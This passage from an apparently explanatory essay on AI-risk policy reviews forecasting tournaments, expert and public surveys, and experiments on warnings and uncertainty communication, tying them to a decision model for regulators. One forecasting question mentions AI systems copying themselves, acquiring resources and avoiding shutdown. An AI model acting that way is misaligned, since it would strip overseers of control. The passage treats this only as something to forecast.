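Gan describes the numbers in his scenario as judgments, not estimates. The 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the one-year lead come from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan derived the productivity of safety research from the same example. The group judged that strict regulation would lower the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated this drop as the effect of a one-year pause during which computing power did not grow. He calculated that, to achieve it, a month of research at the lab's usual level would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger, a rate nobody has measured in a real lab.

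Calibrating a model means choosing inputs to match such judgments. The modeller can then change one judgment at a time to see which ones affect the result most. Calibration cannot show that the judgments are right, because the model would give equally precise answers if the true figure were 2 percent.

| Version of the scenario | Lowest *a* at which Gan's plan works |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 |
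| Full-speed development takes 36 months | 0.59 |
| Full-speed risk is 10 percent, with the ceiling lowered in proportion | 0.69 |
| Half of early safety knowledge does not apply to later models | 1.07 |

In each row, *a* is relative to the productivity that fits that version. The last change matters most because it makes the plan fail even if research is as productive as Gan assumes. Slower development makes the promises easier to keep but raises customers' five-year loss from 13 to 43 percent, because they get nothing for the first four years.

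The full-speed risk, which people argue about most, makes no difference in the table, but only because the ceiling falls with it. If the risk were 10 percent and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 a month, the lab would have to reduce the final model's hazard by a factor of only about 4.4. The value of *a* below which no plan can work would drop from 0.57 to about 0.2. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely would therefore need much less confidence in safety research to accept a fixed monthly ceiling.

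Evidence about how productive safety research is would reduce the services customers must give up for the promises to be kept. If the regulator could rule out any value of *a* below 1, the version of the plan that takes the least from customers would begin with seven and a half months of safety research instead of a year. It would leave customers nearly 40 percent of the lab's computing power during development, and they would lose 4.1 percent of five-year services instead of 13 percent.

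## Forecasting studies: how much more experts know

The models of deference and advice assume that experts have better signals about severity than laypeople do. Researchers can test this by asking both groups to predict the same outcomes and comparing the predictions with what happens. They measure accuracy, which is how close the predictions come to the truth, and calibration, which is whether the stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 75 percent chance happen about 75 percent of the time. A government that compares expected losses needs calibrated advice because it uses the whole range of possible severities as well as the best guess.

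### Forecasts of Covid-19

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) surveyed 140 experts and 2,086 laypeople in the United Kingdom in April 2020. Most of the experts were statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians or epidemiologists. Everyone predicted four quantities for the end of the year and gave, for each one, a range that they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the true value.

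| | Outcome | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Experts whose range was right | Laypeople whose range was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

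The number of deaths is an official count, and the other three outcomes are later estimates.

The experts were more accurate on every question, but the size of their lead varied. On infections, the typical expert was wrong by a factor of about 3 and the typical layperson by a factor of about 26. On deaths, the closest of the four questions to severity in the models, the factors were 2.5 and 3.8. Laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test were wrong about deaths by a factor of 3.3, and the experts' lead over them on this measure was not statistically significant. Laypeople expected the virus to infect far fewer people than it did and to kill a much larger share of those infected, and these errors partly cancelled out in their estimates of deaths.

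Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been more accurate about death rates just because they knew of early estimates that the public had not seen. Although this is still an epistemic advantage, a government could share these estimates with the public in a sentence.

The experts were poorly calibrated. On average, 1.8 of the four outcomes fell inside an expert's ranges and 0.5 inside a layperson's, when three should have. Most experts also expected far fewer deaths than there were, so a minister who took their ranges at face value would probably have prepared for too small an epidemic. Always adjusting expert forecasts upward wouldn't be a reliable correction, because in the 2014 Ebola outbreak experts mostly predicted more deaths than occurred. Only 37 percent of published forecasts in that outbreak came within 50 percent of the actual number. Wider ranges would have helped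 in both cases.

These experts volunteered through social media and answered without preparation, so members of official advisory committees might have done better. But specialists made similar mistakes. In mid-March 2020, 18 American disease modellers predicted how many cases the United States would have reported by 22 March, less than a week later. Their combined 80 percent range was 7,061 to 24,180, and the actual number was 33,404. Their range for American deaths by the end of the year, 195,000 to 1.2 million, did contain the true figure of about 380,000. Computer models do not always predict better than people. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes three comparisons in which human forecasters tended to beat models at predicting cases. In the two about Covid-19, people did worse than a combination of models at predicting deaths.

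The experts a minister hears from may also be worse calibrated than most experts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts who often advised policymakers or gave interviews were more overconfident. Confident people may attract more attention, or seek it out. Weather forecasters, who soon learn whether they were right, are much better calibrated.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

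In 2022, 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts on one of these threats, and others were superforecasters, generalists whose forecasts in past tournaments had been unusually accurate. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, to see whether people who disagreed could change one another's minds.

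*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group changed the other's views much. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for the median superforecaster.

Nobody can check those two figures yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The organisers' scoring of them, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

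| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. By Bayes's rule, a layperson who began with equal trust in the two groups' forecasts of AI progress should favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 after seeing any one of these four results. If the results were independent, all four together would raise the odds to about 65 to 1. But they are far from independent, since a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could explain all of them. The right odds are probably much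 closer to those for a single result.

Another reason for caution is that experts may habitually expect their own field to advance quickly, which could make their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast even if they have no better signals. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

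Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about level with the bottom 3 percent.

However, individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. They would fail in a sudden catastrophe, when a government would most need experts to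 forecast more accurately than the rules do.

The organisers also checked whether the more accurate participants had different views about long-term risks, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence about whom to trust, but these records barely help her choose between 3 percent and 0.38 percent. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

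### Eight weeks of argument about AI

Some critics thought the tournament's participants had not engaged with one another's arguments for long enough. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a version of which appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

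They recruited 11 "concerned" experts and 11 "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 were:

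| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The estimates of Lohn's "skeptical" and "concerned" groups, 0.1 and 25 percent, match the starting medians. If we again treat these estimates as values of *p* in the running example, the sceptics' median stayed below the lower threshold of about 1.0 percent, and the concerned group's stayed above the upper one of about 14.3 percent. Eight weeks of argument therefore did not change which policy either group should prefer. But three of the concerned participants ended between 2.4 and 10 percent, and at least one sceptic ended at 2 percent. In the example, these participants should all prefer the moderate policy.

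Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. They also agreed about much of the future. Both thought there was roughly a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. They disagreed mainly about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

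The two groups disagreed because they had different priors. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Aumann's theorem does not apply to people whose priors differ, so they can share all their evidence and still disagree.

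Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what to conclude from the stalemate. One suggested that the concerned group relied on long arguments because predicting a break with the past takes more explanation than predicting that things will continue. Another agreed but replied that long chains of reasoning about the future usually turn out wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably weak. This reply has merit, because explaining why an argument has to be long doesn't make it more credible.

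### What news would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked which events by 2030 would change the participants' estimates. They called a question about such an event a crux, and measured how informative each one was. Let *u* be someone's current probability of an existential catastrophe, and let *u*₁ and *u*₀ be her probabilities if the answer to the crux is yes or no. If *c* is her probability of a yes, then

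value of information = *c* × *K*(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × *K*(*u*₀, *u*)

where *K*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

*K* measures how much better her forecast would score, on average, if she moved from *p* to *q* and *q* was right. The researchers divided the result by the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which is the most anyone could learn. This gives the share of her uncertainty that the answer should remove.

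In decision theory, by contrast, the value of information is how much it reduces expected loss. The table shows both measures for three cases in the study, using the policies and losses from the running example.

| Estimate now | Chance of a yes | Estimate after a yes | Estimate after a no | Share of uncertainty removed | Fall in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 28% | 15.7% | 2.1% | 0 |
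| 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 5.2% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 9.5% | 0.9 |

The question in the top row is about as informative as the ones the concerned group ranked highly, but it is worth nothing to the government because the strong policy is best whatever the answer. In the middle row, a yes would lower the estimate below 14.3 percent and make the moderate policy best. The question in the bottom row removes the largest share of uncertainty but is worth less than the middle one, because someone whose estimate is 1 percent has little uncertainty to begin with and would lose less from a wrong choice.

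A second measure, the value of discrimination, is the amount by which two people should expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer. If their probabilities are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is

*D* = *K*(*a*, *b*) + *K*(*b*, *a*)

and

value of discrimination = *D* now − [*w* × *D* after a yes + (1 − *w*) × *D* after a no]

The weight *w* is a compromise between their probabilities that the answer is yes, based on the geometric mean of their odds. Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 60 percent whether or not human-level AI arrives. Bob puts it at 1 percent now, but would say 60 percent if human-level AI arrived and 0.4 percent if it did not. If Alice is 99 percent sure that it will arrive and Bob is 99 percent sure that it won't, *w* is one half, and the answer should remove about 40 percent of their disagreement. A negative percentage would mean that the answer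 should increase their disagreement.

None of the study's questions came close to this. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that leading systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but only to 1.00 percent, just below the exact threshold of 1.02 percent in the running example. The median concerned participant's estimate would stay above 20 percent after either answer. Neither answer would therefore change the policy that either group should prefer.

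Another crux was whether AI would solve one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030. The concerned group gave this a 10 percent chance and the sceptics 20 percent. Neither group expected to change its mind much if AI succeeded. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.12 percent if it succeeded and 0.10 percent if it did not, while the concerned group's was slightly lower if it succeeded. It would be useful to test whether people react to such news as they expected, because all these measures rely on people knowing how they will respond.

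Each group also expected to learn a lot from whether people it respected changed their minds. For sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Relying on other people's opinions this way is sensible if they will have seen new evidence, but it could also keep a group's opinion from changing if its members all wait for each other to change first.

### Searching for more informative questions

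Better forecasting questions may exist. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that could lead up to human extinction from AI. Each interviewee named an event that would greatly change their estimate of the risk, then a later event that would change it again, and so on. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters judged how informative the questions were.

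Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and governments would respond ineffectively. Learning the answer should remove 6.3 percent of a superforecaster's uncertainty, compared with 0.3 percent for the best question from the websites. The popular questions tended to be about AI's abilities, while more of the interview questions were about harm and about whether developers can control their systems.

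The factor of nine is rough because it comes from only eight judges. The ranking also uses the information measure, so it cannot show which questions matter most to a government. To find those, researchers would need to list policies with their costs and look for questions whose answers would move people across a threshold.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its ninth survey, from May and June 2026, respondents estimated the probability of an event by the end of 2050 in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median estimates of 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. The lower estimates of extinction that superforecasters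 gave in 2022 therefore do not reflect a general belief that AI is harmless.

The panel also forecast a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The experts' median answers depended on how fast AI advances up to 2030:

| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
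| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In these forecasts, a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely if progress is rapid. But the moderate policy is best in both cases if we use the figures for 2100 as values of *p* in the running example. This panel's median expert is between the thresholds that separate the sceptics from the concerned group, although the three studies asked about different events.

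Forecasters may still be underestimating AI progress. In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of software tasks that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time the tasks take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported that a model had reached 3.1 hours.

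Events seem to have brought experts and superforecasters closer together than debate did. The panel rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale in summer 2025 and again nine months later. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The scale measures importance rather than danger, but the result fits the sceptics' statement in 2023 that demonstrations would persuade them more than theoretical arguments.

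### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard forecasts of this kind. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, a reliable theory or her own track record, and that none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

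Insurers can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from records of many similar drivers, but nothing similar to AI-caused extinction has happened. Forecasters can learn little from past animal extinctions about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Forecasters have no comparable theory of technological progress and how governments respond to it.

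They also argue that someone could greatly exaggerate rare dangers and still have an excellent track record. Suppose one forecaster always knows and reports the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never reports less than 1 percent. If they forecast separate sets of events whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first forecaster to be 95 percent likely to get a better result on a standard score.

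That number is so large because few of the events in the thought experiment are rare. A test made up only of rare events would be much quicker. If a forecaster gives 300 independent events a 1 percent chance each and none of them happens, she is probably exaggerating their chances, since if she were right, the probability that none would happen is less than 5 percent. But the test would have to use other kinds of rare events, and skill at predicting them might not carry over to AI.

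How much the exaggeration matters depends on the stakes. In the running example it would do no harm, because doing nothing is best whether the probability is 1 percent or one in a million. If a catastrophe counted as a loss of 40,000 instead of 400, doing nothing would still be best at one in a million, but the strong policy would be best at 1 percent. The objection is therefore strongest for the largest possible losses, where even very small probabilities can affect which policy is best.

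Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to be powerful or dangerous are more likely to study it. They advise anyone who uses the estimates at all to prefer those of forecasting specialists to those of AI experts. The 2025 scoring, published after their essay, weakens that advice, because the two groups were equally accurate overall and the superforecasters were further off on AI. Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would advance. If faster progress means more danger, as the 2026 panel believes, this mistake would have made their risk estimates too low.

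The essay recommends policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and rejects restrictions on AI development as likely to increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions are likely to increase it. The reader added that policies should also work well if the risk is high. In the running example, no policy works well in both cases. Doing nothing is best if a catastrophe is impossible, but at a 20 percent chance of catastrophe it has an expected loss of 84.8, compared with 38.5 for the strong policy.

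Another reader pointed out that most forecasts are about what will actually happen, including whatever governments do, whereas severity in the models is the loss if the government does nothing. Better forecasters would not solve this problem. If astronomers were sure that people would deflect an approaching asteroid, they would forecast almost no chance of an impact, even though people would still need to deflect it.

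This confusion has already affected the estimates. Six of the concerned participants in the 2023 study lowered theirs, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were taking the danger more seriously. A government that relaxed in response to the lower estimates would remove the cause of the improvement. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by giving a separate probability for each policy, as Saeri and colleagues' experts did when they judged every risk with and without extra efforts to reduce it. The 2026 panel gave separate probabilities for slow and rapid progress, but a government choosing a policy also needs to know how much each option would lower those probabilities.

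## Surveys and experiments: how warnings are given and received

A forecast of danger helps a government only if someone reports it and those who hear it respond sensibly. The models assume that listeners revise their beliefs roughly according to Bayes's rule, and many also assume that an honest expert with bad news will report it. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of both assumptions, usually with imaginary dangers or small sums of money.

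### What the public and AI experts think about AI

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts, all surveyed between August and October 2024.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
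| Expect AI to harm them personally | 43% | 15% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| Are highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Worry more that regulation will be too weak than too strong | about 60% | 56% |

The public was much gloomier about AI in general, but the two groups were close on misinformation and regulation.

The share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38 to 52 percent between December 2022 and August 2023, and it has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since, while AI has advanced enormously. In June 2026, it was 52 percent, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). People may not have responded to news of these advances, or the question may be too coarse to detect a response, since someone who is already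 more concerned than excited has no stronger answer to give. The share who expect fewer jobs did rise, from 64 to 71 percent in under two years.

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked people separately how likely they thought a harm was and how bad it would be. The formula for expected loss requires separate estimates of the two, which neither survey above provides. In October 2023, about 400 registered US voters and 118 machine-learning researchers rated 18 possible harms, from loss of privacy to human extinction, that AI might cause within "a decade or two". Voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for damage. Both groups thought existential harms were less likely than economic ones but far worse. Voters were also more supportive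 of slowing AI development.

These results can be reconciled with the 2026 forecasting panel, in which the public's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 35 percent and the experts' was 62 percent. A general attitude to AI also depends on its expected benefits. If such an event would do 10 units of harm, an expert who gives it a 62 percent chance and expects 20 units of benefit from AI expects a net gain of 13.8 units. A layperson who gives it a 35 percent chance and expects 2 units of benefit expects a net loss of 1.5 units.

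Some evidence suggests that experts do think this way. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Experts generally thought the scenarios more likely than the public did, but saw less risk and more benefit in them. Anyone who expects AI to become very capable has reason to expect more of both its good and bad effects. However, PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* reports that experts thought apocalyptic outcomes highly unlikely, while the public thought them likely.

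Experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did when judging a scenario overall. In the models, this is a difference in losses rather than probabilities, so it gives the public no reason to defer to experts.

### Who counts as an expert

Pew chose its experts from the authors and presenters at 21 conferences, some of them about business, policy or ethics. Gruetzemacher and colleagues chose theirs from authors at the three leading machine-learning conferences. The members of Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel were people who work on AI risk, including staff of government safety institutes. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of that study, reports that the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as now. A minister could therefore hear that experts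 are optimistic or alarmed, depending on which group she asked.

Experts' views also vary with where they work. Among the experts Pew surveyed, 60 percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. This gap fits the models in which advisers have interests of their own. It could also arise because company staff know more about what their employers do to make AI safe, or because people who distrust AI companies avoid working for them.

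The people who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers and got 118 complete responses, or 1.5 percent. If a fifth of researchers were very worried, and the worried ones were three times as likely to respond as the rest, they would make up 43 percent of the sample. Pew Research Center cautions that its expert figures represent only the people who took part.

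Even a perfect sample would not show whether experts or the public are right. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that the gap might mean that experts are complacent about risks they help to create, or that voters overreact to vivid dangers such as terrorism. These surveys also don't show whether the public has heard the experts' opinions. The gap is evidence about deference only if people heard those opinions and rejected them.

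### Why people hold back warnings

Experts who fear a disaster may not warn anyone. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, examined this reluctance in ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5 percent chance of an extremely dangerous new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend a $10 billion vaccine that would prevent all the harm, but the money would be wasted if the virus never appeared. Half imagined that they would be named if they gave the warning, and half that they would stay anonymous. Those who would be named were less willing to warn, averaging 4.56 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.25 for the anonymous group, and more concerned about blame, averaging 4.12 compared with 2.90.

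Other experiments tested whether low probability discourages people from warning. In one, 539 Americans imagined a storm with either a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 percent chance of killing 1 million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same, but participants feared blame more when warning about the unlikely storm (4.39 against 3.65). They were also more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn about it anonymously. Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity when warning about either storm.

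People with relevant jobs showed the same pattern. In a sample of 498 elected local policymakers in the United States, respondents preferred anonymity more strongly for a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million in revenue than for a 99 percent chance of losing $1 million, though the difference was only 0.27 on a five-point scale. A sample of 500 AI researchers worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but major AI risk than for warning of a likely but smaller one (3.56 versus 2.96).

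A simple calculation shows why an unlikely danger is risky to warn about, however severe it is. Suppose that a warner gains credit *c* if the danger appears and suffers blame *k* if it does not, and that its probability is *p*. If she cares only about her reputation, she should warn when

*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *k*

The severity of the danger matters here only if it affects the credit or the blame. At a probability of 5 percent, the credit would have to be more than 19 times the blame.

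The fear of being blamed for a false alarm seems realistic. Participants thought a warning was less justified if the danger then did not appear, even though the warner could not have known this. Judges and lawyers made the same mistake.

The essay *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* suggests that people who see real risks from AI may stay silent for a less selfish reason, the fear of using up credibility that their whole movement will need later. It also warns against rushing to deny that AI safety researchers ever raised a false alarm, because the denial implies that even one would be shameful. Someone who correctly gives each of 20 dangers a 5 percent chance should expect about 19 of them not to happen.

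Such reluctance can make consulting an expert worse than not consulting her. In the running example, the report of an expert who always passes on her alarms is worth 3.46 units. If she instead keeps half of her alarms to herself, whatever the true severity, the chance of catastrophe after she stays silent rises from 0.7 percent to 3.1 percent. A government that knows about her reluctance should respond to silence with the moderate policy, and her advice is then worth only 1.11 units. A government that takes her silence as reassurance does nothing and has an expected loss of 20.04, compared with 17.85 if it had never consulted her.

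### Would anonymous warnings help?

Participants were more willing to warn anonymously, but the researchers had told them that decision-makers would take the warning seriously either way. Outside the study, listeners use a warner's qualifications, record and interests to decide whether to believe her. Anonymity hides these and protects alarmists from blame. An anonymous system could easily raise the public's suspicion of alarmism above about 13 percent, the point at which an alarm no longer justifies the strong policy in the running example.

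Caviola and colleagues propose publishing a warner's estimate, evidence, expertise and perhaps type of employer, but not her name. They also suggest regularly asking experts to list every risk they see, however speculative, so that nobody has to volunteer a warning. Both ideas need testing in real institutions.

People were also more willing to warn when there was objective evidence or when others had already spoken. In a simulation, a few early warners could set off a cascade of warnings. The later warnings would be strong evidence only if the people giving them had reached their views independently and were just waiting for others to speak first.

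The main weakness of these studies is that nobody had to give a real warning. A real warner might lose her job, which would make silence more tempting, but she might also know that people would die if she kept quiet. The experiments are good evidence that concern for reputation discourages warnings about unlikely dangers, but they can't show how many real warnings it has prevented.

### Biased advice in the laboratory

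Experts who do speak may slant what they say. According to the theory of cheap talk, an expert who wants stronger action than the public does can credibly report only broad ranges of severity. Economists have tested this with a game in which one player sees a number and sends a message about it to a second player, who then chooses an action. The payments give the sender a reason to mislead, and both players know how far their interests differ.

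Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that senders conveyed less information when the players' interests were further apart, as Crawford and Sobel had predicted. Average payoffs were also very close to those predicted, but senders consistently revealed more information than predicted. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) surveyed the experiments on such games, and other researchers cite their survey as evidence that interests affect communication in the predicted direction.

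In many of these games, players can send only numbers, while real advisers can argue and plead. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* describes an experiment that let senders write ordinary text. Senders still revealed less as their interests diverged from the receivers', but more than predicted. Text made outcomes more efficient, although senders gained more from it than receivers did.

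Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, found that the vast majority of truthful messages in their strategic game were also the sender's best response to her beliefs about the other player. This suggests that senders reveal so much for strategic reasons more than because they dislike lying. The public therefore has less reason to hope for the same from real advisers, who might be less honest if they understood their audience differently.

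These games support the model's conclusion that the public should prefer experts whose interests are close to its own, and they suggest that biased experts can convey more than the model predicts. They are weaker evidence about advice on AI. The public does not know exactly how far an AI company's interests differ from its own, and a company with billions of dollars at stake has far more reason to learn how to mislead than a student playing for small sums.

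### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

A government needs an expert's whole distribution, but experts may fear that people will trust them less if they admit to being unsure. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read an estimate of unemployment in the United Kingdom, the number of tigers in India or past global warming. Some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the number was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". Their average ratings were:

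| | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to trust in the number or its source, while the verbal statement reduced both. When the researchers pooled the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.03. The verbal statement lowered them by 0.55 and 0.21. On the BBC website, 1,531 readers saw an article saying unemployment had risen to 3.9 percent. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" did not affect their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

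Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 percent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and did not significantly affect trust in its source. A second experiment, in the United Kingdom, included a forecast of about 591 deaths a day in the following week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 did not significantly reduce trust in the forecast or the forecasters.

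Later reviews have mostly had similar results. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source, although most of the studies used fictitious communicators. Experts who worry about their reputations can therefore usually give a range without much risk.

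The evidence is less reassuring when experts disagree. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) reviewed 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement had a small negative effect of 0.12. Disagreement is the main kind of uncertainty about AI catastrophe. The top of Kerr and colleagues' hospital range was about three times the bottom, whereas the concerned group's median in the 2023 AI study was 250 times the sceptics'. People might react differently to a gap that large.

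Listeners' prior beliefs may also matter. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) argue in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that communicating uncertainty reduces people's trust in evidence that supports what they already believe. If so, an expert who admits uncertainty in a warning would lose the most trust among people who already share her worry. But in an experiment on migration statistics, van der Bles and colleagues found that people's attitudes to immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty.

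It may also matter who admits the uncertainty. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study in which college students read news articles about cancer research. They rated scientists as more trustworthy when the scientists acknowledged the limitations of their own work, and their ratings of the scientists' expertise did not change. But most of these experiments measure trust right after people read a message, so they don't show what happens to trust when the expert turns out to be wrong.

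### Do listeners use what they hear?

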